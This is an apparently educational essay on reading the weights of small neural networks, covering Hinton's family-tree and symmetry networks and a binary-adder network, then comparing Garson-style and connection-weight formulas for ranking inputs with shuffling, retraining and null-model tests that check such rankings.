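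A weight that reduces the error stops changing when training increases it as fast as decay shrinks it. Hinton used a learning rate of 0.01 for most of the training, and each step also carried over 90% of the previous one. If shrinking a weight w would raise the error at a steady rate g, training adds 0.01 × g/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1g to the weight in each sweep, and decay removes 0.002w. The two are equal when w = 50g, so the error depends twice as steeply on a weight that is twice as large.

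In this sense, Hinton could say that the final size of a weight indicates its usefulness. The sense is limited because g describes the effect of a slight change in the weight. Removing the weight altogether could raise the error by much more or much less than one would estimate from g.

Without weight decay, the network reached negligible error after 573 sweeps, but Hinton trained it for 1,500 sweeps with decay to get the weights in the diagram.

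Decay can make an important split look less important than it is. It is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of the squares of the weights, and this penalty is smaller when two hidden units share a job. A single weight of 4 adds 4² = 16 to the sum, whereas two weights of 2 add only 2² + 2² = 8. Hinton observed that two units sometimes developed very similar weights, each half the size that a single unit would have needed. The split then appears in the diagram as two faint copies, so near-duplicates should count together. They can also arise without decay, as cybertronai's three nationality units show.

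### Networks that do arithmetic

So far, the names given to hidden units have referred to groups of people. In some networks, the weights instead follow a numerical pattern, which can be easier to verify. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six on/off inputs and two hidden units to detect whether the input pattern was symmetrical about its middle. The weights into one hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2.

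Inputs in mirrored positions have equal and opposite weights, so they cancel if both are on. Any symmetrical pattern therefore gives a sum of zero, and a negative bias keeps the hidden unit off. The sizes of the weights are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible patterns on one side gives a different sum, which only its mirror image on the other side can cancel. The second hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so every asymmetrical pattern turns on one of the two, and that unit turns off the output.

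This reading explains every weight into the hidden units, and anyone can check it against all 64 inputs. It also fits new networks. The rerun in cybertronai's *Hinton Problems* (2026) produced a ratio of 1:1.994:3.969, and jerryy33 found the same doubling.

Primozic (2023), in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, found a similar pattern in a larger network. The network's task is to add two eight-bit numbers and output the sum in eight bits, starting again from zero after 255. Each input bit is encoded as 1 or −1, with −1 standing for binary 0. Primozic started with a much bigger network and cut it down to layers of 12, 10 and 8 units, with 422 weights and biases in total. The first layer uses an activation function Primozic designed, shaped like one period of a flattened sine wave, and the other layers use tanh.

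Primozic expected the network to imitate an electronic adder, with units acting as logic gates and passing carries along. At first the printed weights made no sense. But many were close to round values such as 0, 0.5 and 1, so Primozic repeatedly rounded those weights during training and let the network adjust each time. Once the network's answers were perfect again, the first layer showed a pattern in which the weights doubled from one bit to the next and matching bits of the two numbers had matching weights.

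One unit, for example, has weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 from three neighbouring bits of the first number, the same weights from the same bits of the second, and a bias of −0.25. Switching a bit from −1 to 1 raises the total input by twice its weight, so the three bits raise it by 0.5, 1 and 2. If the bits count as 1, 2 and 4, the total input is half the sum of the two three-bit numbers, minus a constant. The unit therefore adds the two numbers before applying its activation function. Primozic compares this to a digital-to-analogue converter, a circuit that turns a string of bits into a single voltage.

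The pattern doesn't cover every weight. In six of the twelve units, including that one, one pair of matching bits has weights close to 1 and −1, so equal bits cancel instead of adding up. Primozic does not discuss these pairs in the summary.

Primozic checked the reading in three ways:

- Plotting the activity of several first-layer units as the sum increased gave smooth waves, including ones that repeated every 4, 8 and 32 steps. Binary digits also repeat at regular intervals as one counts upwards, so a single unit can supply most of what an output bit needs.
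- The weights in the later layers mostly routed and combined these waves, and the tanh units pushed the results towards −1 and 1.
- A network retrained with an ordinary sine function in the first layer worked in much the same way, with weights that were fractions of π.

The third check is the most persuasive, since a sine wave repeats every 2π and weights that produce the right periods should change scale to match. But Primozic removed no units and did not predict which sums would go wrong if one were missing. He was also able to read the network only after rounding the weights, so his reading applies to the altered network. Primozic took a related approach in *Growing Sparse Computational Graphs with RNNs*, training recurrent networks with so few connections that one can draw them as graphs and work out their solutions from the drawing.

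### Names chosen after the fact

The main objection to naming units is that a reader who looks hard enough can find a name for any unit. Suppose a network has three hidden units that each split eight items evenly, and the reader has five attributes in mind that also split them evenly. Eight items can be split evenly in 35 ways, so with 15 comparisons between units and attributes, arbitrary splits would produce 15/35, or about 0.43, exact matches on average. If the three units' splits are independent, the chance of at least one match is 37%.

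Allowing exceptions makes chance matches much more common. For any attribute, another 16 of the 35 splits differ from it only by exchanging one item on each side. A reader who accepts those as noisy versions of the attribute should expect about 7.3 matches (15 × 17/35) from a meaningless code. Adding attributes while looking at the diagram also increases chance matches, and it leaves no record of how many attributes the reader tried.

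Chance matches are less likely with more items. Twenty-four people can be split into two equal groups in 1,352,078 ways, so if the weights into Hinton's unit 1 separate the English from the Italians exactly, chance is a very poor explanation. Even a reader who compares six units with five attributes, and counts a split as a match when swapping one person from each group would make it exact, should expect only about 0.003 matches by chance.

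The evidence for naming a unit like number 6 is weaker than it looks, because its 24 weights amount to only 12 independent checks if the unit treats each English person and their Italian counterpart alike. Twelve items can be divided into two equal groups in 462 ways, so 30 comparisons would produce about 0.06 exact matches by chance, or about 2.4 matches if the reader allows one swap between the groups. A name like "branch of the family" therefore needs either a nearly perfect fit or some other support.

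Hinton suggests avoiding part of the problem by listing the people for whom a unit is active, without claiming that its activity means "old". This settles arguments about what the network understands, but a reader still has to show that the list helps to express the regularities of the task.

A better reply is to fix the attributes before looking at any weights. For the family trees, the reader would write down nationality, generation, branch and sex, along with how many exceptions to allow. The reader would then count every attribute on the list, including those that match nothing. Hinton's report that none of the units for people marked sex is valuable because most readers would have listed sex among the first attributes. Primozic's result is valuable for a similar reason, since the expected logic gates did not appear.

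The reader should then shuffle the people's names many times to see how often the same list produces equally good matches. Trying the list on an untrained network is also useful. In *family_trees*, the hidden activities have a fair amount of structure even with random weights, because the questions and answers themselves overlap.

The strongest test of a unit's name is to predict how the network's answer will change when we change the unit's activity. Suppose the network receives Colin and "aunt", and we set unit 1 to the value it has for Alfonso. If unit 1 carries nationality and the other five units respond almost identically to Colin and Alfonso, the resulting code is very close to Alfonso's, and the answer should change from Margaret and Jennifer to Alfonso's aunts, Gina and Angela. Hinton relied on the diagram and the test facts and did not report this experiment, but anyone who retrains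 the network can do it in a few minutes.

If the answer moved to the wrong generation instead, the name would be wrong or incomplete. If the answer didn't change, either the later layers don't use unit 1 or other units encode nationality too. The second explanation would be likely in cybertronai's network, so a fair test would have to change all three nationality units together. The reader should choose that group before seeing the result, because choosing it afterward would be another way to make the name fit.

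In some networks, every unit will fail these tests, yet the weights are still readable. Adler and colleagues classify weights and biases by sign and look for patterns that run across many units. In their account of networks that compute logical expressions, the inputs to a feature share a pattern over several units, and each unit takes part in several such patterns. A name for one unit would therefore mix unrelated features, but the whole pattern can have a clear role.

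## Ranking categories of input by the weight they carry

A reader can rank a network's inputs without naming any of its hidden units, by adding up the weights from each input to all the hidden units. This total is called the input's weight use, and there are several formulas for it. With some corrections, the same method works for whole categories of input.

The eight-letter encoder shows why such a ranking can stay the same even when the code is arbitrary. The letter weights we gave it earlier are all +10 or −10, so their absolute values (the sizes without the signs) add up to 30 for each letter, whatever its code. If we add colour inputs with weights of zero, the letters always outrank the colours, although the splits differ from one code to the next.

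The sum of absolute weights over all the hidden units stays the same if the units are reordered or a unit's signs flip, and it doesn't depend on what any unit stands for. Retraining is a harder test because a new seed can change the sizes of the weights as well as their pattern. The ranking should recur if the task makes the network rely on one category more than another, as it does for letters and colours when there are only three hidden units.

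### Four formulas and a small example

Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, two hidden units and one output. The weights from A to the hidden units are 3 and 1, those from B are 1 and 1, and the output weights are 1 and 4.

The simplest formula uses only the first layer:

U_i = Σ_j |w_ij|

A scores 4 and B scores 2, or 67% and 33% of the total. The user rboire proposed this sum on the official forum for the statistics software SAS, reasoning that the hidden layers could be left out because every input connects to all of them. But the sum counts each hidden unit equally, even though the second unit in the example has four times the output weight of the first.

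The second formula multiplies each incoming weight by the outgoing weight of the same hidden unit:

U_i = Σ_j |w_ij| |v_j|

A scores 3×1 + 1×4 = 7 and B scores 1×1 + 1×4 = 5, which are 58% and 42% of the total. If there are several outputs, |v_j| is the sum of the unit's absolute weights to all of them.

This sum sets an upper limit on an input's effect. A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so if A rises by 1, the total input to the output unit changes by at most 7/4. For tanh and ReLU units, whose slope is at most 1, the limit is 7. The actual change can be much smaller, because effects through different hidden units may cancel. A small sum is therefore better evidence than a large one, since it proves that the input can't have much effect.

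The third formula, which David Garson published in 1991, begins by dividing each hidden unit's incoming weight into shares. A has 3/4 of the absolute weight into the first unit and 1/2 of the weight into the second. B has 1/4 and 1/2. Each share is then multiplied by the unit's absolute output weight:

U_i = Σ_j |v_j| × |w_ij| / (Σ_m |w_mj|)

A scores 0.75×1 + 0.5×4 = 2.75 and B scores 0.25×1 + 0.5×4 = 2.25, or 55% and 45% of the total. The formula assumes that a hidden unit's influence depends only on its output weight, regardless of the size of its incoming weights.

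The fourth formula, the connection-weight sum, keeps the signs:

U_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

In the example it gives 7 and 5 again, because all the weights are positive. If the second output weight were −4, A would score −1 and B −3. Both inputs would lower the output on balance, and B would have the larger effect. The other formulas would give the same scores as before.

The signed sum is exact when the hidden units are linear. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* points out that one can then read each input's contribution directly from the network's coefficients. With sigmoid units, the sum assumes that all the hidden units respond about equally strongly to changes in their total input.

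### Two versions of Garson's method

A reader who runs a standard software tool on this example may get 62.5% and 37.5% from "Garson's algorithm" instead of 55% and 45%. The tool computes the absolute products first and then divides them by their total at each hidden unit:

U_i = Σ_j |w_ij| |v_j| / (Σ_m |w_mj| |v_j|)

The output weight |v_j| appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The remaining shares add up to 1.25 for A and 0.75 for B.

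Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An empirical measure of element contribution in neural networks*, give the first version of Garson's measure, in which output weights multiply the shares. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* does the same. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, attribute the cancelling version to Garson. The code in *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, from the R package NeuralNetTools, also uses the cancelling version.

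The cancelling version may come from a 1995 paper by Goh. The NeuralNetTools package cites that paper's appendix for details, and another page of the package, *Variable importance using connection weights*, describes Garson's algorithm as "modified by Goh 1995".

The cancellation is easy to overlook in the algebra. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* gives the formula with output weights, then simplifies it to one without them. This version counts a hidden unit with almost no influence on the output as much as the most influential one. If the second output weight in the example were 400 instead of 4, A would still get 62.5%, whereas the version that multiplies by the output weights would give both inputs about 50%.

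Rescaling a ReLU unit, which leaves the network's output the same, affects some of the formulas but not others. If we divide the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiply its output weight by 10, the scores change as follows:

| Formula | A and B before | A and B after |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute first-layer weights | 67% and 33% | 54% and 46% |
| Absolute products | 58% and 42% | 58% and 42% |
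| Garson, output weights multiply | 55% and 45% | 68% and 32% |
| Garson, output weights cancel | 62.5% and 37.5% | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| Signed connection weights | 58% and 42% | 58% and 42% |

This is a good reason to prefer one of the product-based formulas for ReLU networks. The cancelling version of Garson's method is also unaffected, but only because it ignores the output weights.

At least one more formula is called Garson's. *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* gives one that includes squared weights. Anyone who publishes a ranking should therefore include the formula as well as its name.

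### Hidden units that barely respond

All of these formulas leave out the biases, although a large bias can keep a hidden unit's activity almost constant. This seems to happen in the example network in the NeuralNetTools documentation, where the first hidden unit has weights of 1.49 and 0.16 from the two inputs and a bias of 13.12. If the unit is a sigmoid and the inputs stay between −1 and 1, its total input is at least 11.47, so its activity is always above 0.9999.

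Only the second hidden unit can respond to the inputs, and its input weights are −0.19 and −0.16, which give the first input 54% of the weight. The formulas give it between 68% and 84%, largely because of that 1.49.

Mak and Blanning make this objection to Garson's formula and to an earlier signed sum by Yoon and colleagues. They correct for it by multiplying each product by the average slope of the hidden unit:

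U_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j v_j

For a sigmoid unit, s_j is the average of h_j(1 − h_j) over the training examples. The stuck unit's slope would be about 0.00001 or less, which effectively removes the unit from the sum. This correction requires running the network on data, so it no longer relies on the weights alone.

Mak and Blanning applied the three formulas to a network that predicted whether a firm should launch a new product. The network had seven inputs and three hidden units, and its training data came from the judgements of 36 MBA students. All three formulas ranked the firm's position in its market first. Two statistical methods and a decision-tree method, fitted separately to the same data, put expected growth in demand first. No one knew the true ranking, so the comparison can't show which ranking was better.

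### Tests against a known ranking

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, avoided this problem by generating random data with numerical relationships they had defined, so they knew how the inputs should rank. An earlier comparison of methods used in ecology had relied on real measurements.

The signed connection-weight sum did best, with an average similarity of 0.92 between its rankings and the true ones, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. It was also the only method that consistently ranked every input correctly. The others identified the first few at most, and some identified none. Garson's method, the one ecologists used most, came last, though its low score may not apply to both versions of the method.

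Ranking inputs by how much they matter in the data can give a different order from ranking them by how much a network relies on them. If a network learned the wrong relationship, a formula could describe the network accurately and still score badly against the data.

The main later challenge comes from Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*. They argue that the results of Olden's method depend heavily on the network's structure and starting weights. They prefer to calculate the slope of the output with respect to each input at every training example, and they illustrate this with a network trained on

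Y = X1² − 0.5·X2 + noise

and given a third input, X3, that has no effect on Y. The average slope was −0.005 for X1, −0.486 for X2 and −0.003 for X3. By that measure, X1 looks as irrelevant as X3, because its effect is negative on one side of zero and positive on the other. Squaring the slopes before averaging, and taking the square root afterwards, gives 1.94, 0.49 and 0.03, which puts X1 clearly first.

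Like the average slope, the connection-weight sum can hide an input's influence because opposing effects cancel. Two sigmoid units with weights of 2 and −2 from X1, biases of −3 and output weights of 1 produce a U-shaped response to X1. The signed sum for X1 is 2 − 2 = 0, but the absolute products add up to 4. This example doesn't contradict the 0.92 that Olden and colleagues reported, but it is a reason not to expect such a score when an input's effect changes direction.

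Pizarroso and colleagues also trained 50 networks at each of three sizes, with 1, 10 and 20 hidden units. Among networks with enough hidden units to predict the output well, their slope measures hardly varied. This is good evidence that slopes are more stable than weights, although they too require data.

The signed sum can also fail on a linear task. Kingston and colleagues generated a series in which each value depended on three earlier ones:

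x_t = 0.3x_(t−1) − 0.6x_(t−4) − 0.5x_(t−9) + noise

One network with two hidden units received the previous 15 values, only three of which it needed. Its largest signed sums were 3.53 and 3.50, for the values 13 and 12 steps back, neither of which belongs in the equation. The largest sum for an input that does belong was −1.34. Yet the network's error was 0.542, slightly lower than the 0.544 of a network with only the three correct inputs and no hidden units. The plotted outputs of the two networks almost coincided, so the values 13 and 12 steps back probably mattered less than their large sums suggest.

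Kingston and colleagues could rank the inputs reliably only once they had a way to tell which sums could arise by chance. They used a version of a randomisation test from Olden and Jackson (2002), in which they shuffled the target values to destroy any real relationship with the inputs and retrained the network many times. They kept an input only if its signed sum was larger than 95% of the sums for the same input in the shuffled runs. After four rounds of removing inputs and retraining, only the three correct inputs remained, with sums of 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56.

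Researchers still use connection weights to rank inputs. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* (2024) ranks the genes in a network trained on blood pressure data this way, but notes that none of the available methods "is considered gold standard".

### From single inputs to categories

These comparisons rank single inputs. A category with one-hot inputs has several weights at each hidden unit, and adding up their sizes can rank the categories incorrectly.

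Suppose three colours each connect to a hidden unit with a weight of 3. Exactly one colour is on at a time, so the unit always receives 3 from the colour inputs. We could set all three weights to zero and raise the unit's bias by 3, and the network would behave identically. The absolute weights add up to 9, but changing the colour has no effect. If the weights were 1, −1 and 0, their absolute values would add up to only 2, yet changing the colour could change the unit's total input by as much as 2.

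Sarle, who maintained an online FAQ about neural networks, explains that the units of a one-hot group together duplicate the bias. He suggests leaving one of them out unless the network uses weight decay or a similar method. The sum of absolute weights then depends on which one the designer leaves out. For example, if three colours have weights of 1, −1 and 0, leaving out the first means the other two need weights of −2 and −1 to keep the network's behaviour the same, and their absolute values add up to 3. Leaving out the third colour instead keeps the weights 1 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 2.

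Weight decay reduces the unused constant but doesn't always remove it. If decay applies equally to the bias, the three weights of 3 and a bias of 0 would settle towards weights of 0.75 and a bias of 2.25, before any further shrinkage. Of all the values that leave the total input unchanged, these have the smallest sum of squares. The three useless weights still add up to 2.25, more than the 2 for the weights that matter.

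The solution is to measure how far the weights spread around their average. For category c at hidden unit j, the average and the spread are

m_jc = Σ_i p_i w_ij

s_jc = √(Σ_i p_i (w_ij − m_jc)²)

where the sums cover the units in the category and p_i is the fraction of examples in which unit i is on. The spread is the standard deviation of what the category adds to the hidden unit's total input. If the colours are equally common, the weights 3, 3 and 3 have a spread of zero, and 1, −1 and 0 have a spread of 0.82.

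Ranking categories by spread also corrects for the number of units in each. Suppose that at one hidden unit, four of the eight letters have weights of 1 and the other four −1, while the two sizes, large and small, have weights of 2 and −2. The absolute weights add up to 8 for letter and 4 for size. But only one letter and one size are on at a time, so the letter moves the total input by 1 in either direction and the size by 2. If all values are equally common within their category, the spreads are 1 and 2, and size ranks first.

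The fractions p_i correct for how often each value occurs. If only 1% of the examples are small, the spread for size falls to 4 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.40, and letter ranks first again. The correction also excludes the random weights from the green unit, which was never on during training, because its p_i is zero.

Whether to make this correction depends on the question. In a network that recommends medicines, a rare allergy should be decisive when it is present. Someone checking for that should use the range of the weights, which is 4 for size no matter how rare small items are.

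Numerical inputs need a correction for their units of measurement. A weight of 2 for a distance in kilometres has the same effect as a weight of 0.002 for the distance in metres. Sarle points out more generally that changing the weights and biases can exactly undo any rescaling of an input. Multiplying the absolute weight by the input's standard deviation removes the dependence on units and gives a spread that can be compared with that of a one-hot category.

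To rank categories by absolute products, we replace the size of an incoming weight with the category's spread:

U_c = Σ_j s_jc |v_j|

The signed version is the spread of the sums Σ_j w_ij v_j across the values in the category. Moving a constant between the weights and the bias shifts all the sums equally, so their spread doesn't change.

Correlated categories can still make the ranking unreliable. If every example with France also has the euro, and every example with Japan has the yen, the network can take the same information from either category or divide it between them. Country might rank first after one training run and currency after the next. Unless the question requires separating them, it is safer to combine them into one category before ranking.

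### How to word a ranking

The percentages are much less reliable than the order. csiu (2017), in *Day32*, recalculates the importance of each input from the weights of a network with three inputs and four hidden units, taken from a 2013 paper by Ibrahim. The connection-weight sum gives the inputs 69%, 21% and 10%, and the cancelling version of Garson's method gives them 57%, 25% and 18%. The multiplying version would give 65%, 23% and 12%. All three produce the same order, but the top input's share is nearly seven times the bottom one's under the connection-weight sum and only about three times under the cancelling version.

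The NeuralNetTools documentation advises comparing only the relative signs and sizes of the connection-weight sums within one model, not between models. Comparing the order of inputs across seeds is still reasonable, because that doesn't require the scores to be on the same scale.

A careful researcher might write, "Letter ranked above colour in all ten networks, as measured by the spread of the incoming weights multiplied by the absolute outgoing weights." This sentence includes the formula and the number of networks in which the result held. The weights can't support the claim that "letter is four times as important as colour". They also can't support "letter matters more for this task", since another network might solve the same task differently.

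If the upper limit on a category's effect is small enough, the reader can conclude that the category never changes the network's answer. In the eight-letter encoder constructed earlier, the total input to an output is about +10 for the right letter and −10 or lower for the others. Suppose we add colour weights that differ by at most 0.1 at each of the three hidden units. Changing the colour can then change each hidden activity by at most 0.1/4 = 0.025. With outgoing weights of size 20, the total input to an output changes by at most 3 × 0.025 × 20 = 1.5, which is too little to change which letter the network names.

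Without such a limit, a ranking is mainly useful for deciding what to test first. In *The ANNIGMA-wrapper approach to fast feature selection for neural nets*, Hsu, Huang and Schuschel (2002) searched for a good subset of the inputs by training networks on different subsets. Trying many subsets took too long, so they ranked the inputs by a score calculated from the weights and used the ranking to direct the search.

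## Testing whether a ranking reflects what the network uses

A ranking of inputs by weight is a prediction about how the network behaves. If letter ranks above colour, changing the letters should affect the answers more than changing the colours does. Anyone with the network and some data can test this. The prediction can fail in several ways, all of which occur in networks small enough to check by hand.

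### Four ways a ranking can fail

The following network has three inputs and two tanh hidden units:

output = tanh(2a + b + c) − tanh(2a − b + c)

The hidden units have output weights of 1 and −1, so the connection-weight sum for a is 2 − 2 = 0. For b it is 1 + 1 = 2, and for c it is 0. Garson's method puts a first instead, with 50% of the weight, and gives b and c 25% each. When c is 0, the outputs are:

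| | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | −1.52 | 0 | 1.52 |
| a = 2 | −0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |

Changing a does nothing when b is 0, but when b is 1 or −1, raising a from 0 to 2 removes almost all of b's effect. The input a is a gate that controls whether b affects the output, and a list of scores can't show that.

How much each input matters also depends on the data. Suppose a is 0 or 2 equally often, b is −1 or 1 equally often, and c is always 0. If we replace each example's value of a with one drawn at random from the data, the mean squared change in the output is 1.15. The same test gives 2.32 for b and 0 for c. For these data, then, b matters most, a has about half as much effect, and c has none. The connection-weight sum gives a no importance. Garson's method ranks a above b, even after we correct for how much each input varies, when the split is 67% to 33%.

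Slopes also fail here, although they worked well when an input had a U-shaped effect. The root mean square slope over these examples is 0.59 for b but only 0.014 for a, because changing a slightly from 0 or 2 hardly alters the output. Nearly all the change in output happens between those two values, where there are no examples.

The second failure is cancellation. Take two ReLU units and add them together:

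output = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

This is the size of the difference between a and b. If both inputs are 0 or 1, the output is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Only a and b affect the output, yet both of their connection-weight sums are 1 − 1 = 0. If we add an input d that ranges from −1 to 1 and has a weight of 0.1 to each hidden unit, its sum is 0.2, so it ranks first. But the output is still at least 0.9 when a and b differ and at most 0.2 when they match, so d never changes the answer to "are they different?"

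Absolute products rank these three inputs correctly, but they can fail in other networks. In ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), the products of incoming and outgoing weights for a are 1 and −1, and the output is the absolute value of a. In ReLU(a) − ReLU(a), the products are again 1 and −1, but the output is always 0. Any formula that scores an input from these products alone gives the input a the same score in both networks.

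Inputs that always agree cause a different problem. If two inputs always have the same value x, a hidden unit receives (w₁ + w₂)x from them. Weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 10 and −6 all give the unit 4x on every training example, although their absolute values add up to 4, 4 and 16.

The starting weights decide which of these combinations a network ends up with. Training makes the same correction to both weights at every step, so the difference between them never changes. If the weights need to total 4, they end at 2.15 and 1.85 when they start at 0.2 and −0.1, but at 5 and −1 when they start at 3 and −3. He, Tsai and Ward (2022) prove a general version of this for ReLU networks in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce the error, leaves the first-layer weights unchanged in any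 direction missing from the training data.

Small starting weights or weight decay give the two copies nearly equal weights, which can also make the ranking misleading. If each copy has a weight of 2, an unrelated input with a weight of 3 outranks both, even though the information the copies share has a total weight of 4. The equal split also requires the copies to have the same scale. If one copy's values are ten times as large, its weight grows ten times as fast, and it ends up supplying about 99% of the combined effect. *engGNN* (2026) classifies diseases from biological data and ranks its inputs with an extended connection-weight formula. It standardises every input before training to make the weights comparable.

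The fourth failure involves inputs that never vary, such as the green unit described earlier, whose weights keep their random starting values unless they decay. The proof by He and colleagues covers this case directly. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a similar result for a classifier, adding that the frozen part of the weights never affects the training loss. With 12 hidden units and starting weights spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3, the green unit's absolute weights would add up to about 1.8. A useful input that acts through a single weight of 1.5 would rank below it. (An input that is always on is slightly different. Training does change its weights, but they only act as a second bias.)

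These leftover weights can still affect the network's output on new data. He and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.14% accuracy, then altered its first-layer weights in the direction in which the images varied least. The output for an image of a 2 stayed the same until they changed the image in that direction as well. Similarly, the first green letter the network receives would pass through weights that training never corrected.

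### Shuffling a category

The easiest check is to shuffle one category in the data and see how much the network's accuracy drops. To test colour, we randomly shuffle the colours among the examples, moving the whole one-hot group together so that every example still has exactly one colour. We then run the network without changing its weights, and average the drop in accuracy over several shuffles.

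If the eight-letter network makes no mistakes and all letters are equally common, shuffling the letters lowers its accuracy from 100% to 12.5%, while shuffling the colours has no effect. The method also works on the cancellation example, where shuffling either a or b lowers accuracy on "are they different?" from 100% to 50%. An input that never varied gets a score of zero. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, proposed a version for neural networks in ecology that randomises each input in turn to measure its contribution to the predictions.

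Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the result model reliance and define it as a ratio:

reliance = loss with the input scrambled / loss with the original data

A reliance of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and a reliance of 1 means that the loss stays the same. When a network makes almost no errors, the drop in accuracy is easier to interpret, because dividing by a loss close to zero produces very large ratios.

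Shuffling is less reliable when categories are correlated, because it creates examples that could not occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy separately from sex produces pregnant men. Such cases do not appear in the training data, so the network's outputs for them may be badly wrong.

One test used ten inputs with chosen coefficients, five of them equal. Shuffling the inputs to a network with 20 hidden units ranked them correctly when they were independent. When two of the five equal inputs had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked those two above the other three, and often above an input whose coefficient was 20% larger.

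Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the test with a restricted shuffle. They convert the values to a bell-shaped scale, which keeps the shuffled examples close to the real ones, then predict an input from the others and shuffle only the prediction error. Measured this way, the true importance of each correlated input falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. With a neural network, plain shuffling still gave a value near 0.167, whereas restricted shuffling came close to 0.033.

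I̶n that experiment the plain result is not exactly an error.

The network had learned the underlying formula almost perfectly, so 0.167 is a fair measure of how much its output changes when one input changes alone. 0.033 measures the information that only this input supplies. Someone asking what a network relies on may want 0.167, provided the network behaves sensibly on unusual combinations of inputs.

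Borgonovo and colleagues predicted house prices in Boston with a linear regression that included interactions between inputs. Plain shuffling ranked an input called ZN first, with an importance of about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices. Restricted shuffling reduced that to 0.72. For a small neural network on the same data, plain shuffling inflated one input's importance by about 300%, but the same two inputs ranked highest with both methods.

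With one-hot categories, the simplest precaution is to shuffle correlated categories, such as country and currency, together. One could instead shuffle currency only among examples from the same country, and country only among examples with the same currency. But if each country has its own currency, this changes nothing, and both would score zero even if the network depended heavily on the pair.

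### Retraining without the category

Removing a category and training a new network avoids impossible examples, since the new network only receives the kind of data it trained on. Hooker and Mentch describe a variant that shuffles the input before retraining, which keeps the number of inputs the same.

Retraining shows what the task requires, which may differ from what the original network uses. Suppose a network relies entirely on country and ignores currency, although the two always match. Shuffling country ruins its answers, but a network retrained without country does just as well by using currency. You would have to retrain without both to see that the task needs one of them.

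The reverse combination, in which colour is necessary but the network ignores it, should not occur, because deleting the colour inputs from that network would leave one that works equally well. If a network retrained without colour does worse, it has trained badly, and retraining with a few more seeds should show this.

Fisher and colleagues make the same distinction by measuring the range of reliance on an input across all models in a class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. They call this range "model class reliance". A lowest value of 1 means that at least one of these models does not rely on the input, while a lowest value of 2 means that they all do.

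They used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates the risk of reoffending, without access to the program. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. That conclusion assumes that their class contained at least one good model that relied on these factors as much as COMPAS does. They noted that calculating the range for neural networks remained an open problem. Training with many seeds gives a sample of good networks, but probably understates the range, because training may never reach some good networks.

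Retraining can test a whole ranking as well as a single input. Watts and Worner, in *Null-model Validation of MLP Input Contribution Analysis in Ecology*, trained 1,000 networks for each of four insect species to predict from 135 climate variables whether the species lived in a region. They ranked the variables by weight, using Olden and Jackson's method, then trained new networks on the top-ranked variables and others on the same number of randomly chosen ones. They repeated this with nine set sizes, from four or five variables to about 90. The top-ranked variables gave better accuracy in all 36 comparisons, so the weights carried information about the task. But beating random selection is a weak test, and these were accuracies on the training data.

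### Seeds, untrained networks and chance

Next, we train the network from ten different seeds and check whether the ranking recurs. If letter and colour were equally likely to come first, the chance of letter leading in all ten networks would be 1 in 1,024. When the order varies, shuffling each network's inputs helps to explain why. If the shuffling results vary in the same way, the networks rely on different inputs. If they stay the same, the formula's ranking reflects differences in the weights that don't change which inputs the networks rely on.

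However, letter and colour may not be equally likely to come first. In an untrained network with eight letters and four colours, the absolute weights from the letters add up to about twice as much as those from the colours, because there are twice as many. Using the spread of the weights instead removes most of this advantage, but some remains because four random numbers tend to lie closer to their own average than eight do. For normally distributed starting weights, the average spread at a hidden unit is about 13% larger for letter.

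The remedy is to apply the same formula to a few hundred untrained networks. If letter already leads in 70% of them, a lead in seven out of ten trained networks is not evidence that training produced it. An importance method that gives similar results before and after training cannot be describing what the network learned. In work on brain recordings that Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues cite, the popular saliency method failed a check of this kind and DeepLIFT passed. Language models' interpretations of printed weights need the same control.

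Training a network on random data shows what its weights look like when there is nothing to learn, which an untrained network can't show. Linden and Yarnold (2019), in *Multi-Layer Perceptron Neural Net Model Identifies Effect in Random Data*, gave a network 1,000 examples with ten random inputs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.724 on its training data but 0.507 in cross-validation, which tests a network on examples it has not seen. Its weights had fit chance patterns in the training data, and a ranking of them would have looked no different from a ranking of any other network's weights.

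Olden and Jackson designed their 2002 randomisation test, described earlier, for this problem. The connection-weight sums from networks trained on shuffled targets form a null distribution, the sums to expect if the inputs were unrelated to the target. An input passes only if its real sum is larger in magnitude than 95% of its null sums.

Kingston and colleagues tested hidden units in a similar way. Their procedure started with five units and removed them all, which was correct because the series they had generated was linear. This took seven rounds when they trained with back-propagation and four with a method that searches more widely for the best weights.

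A single round can easily keep a useless input. If 12 irrelevant inputs are independent and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass in 46% of rounds. A stricter threshold fixes this but needs more shuffled networks, because 99 of them cannot establish a probability below 1%.

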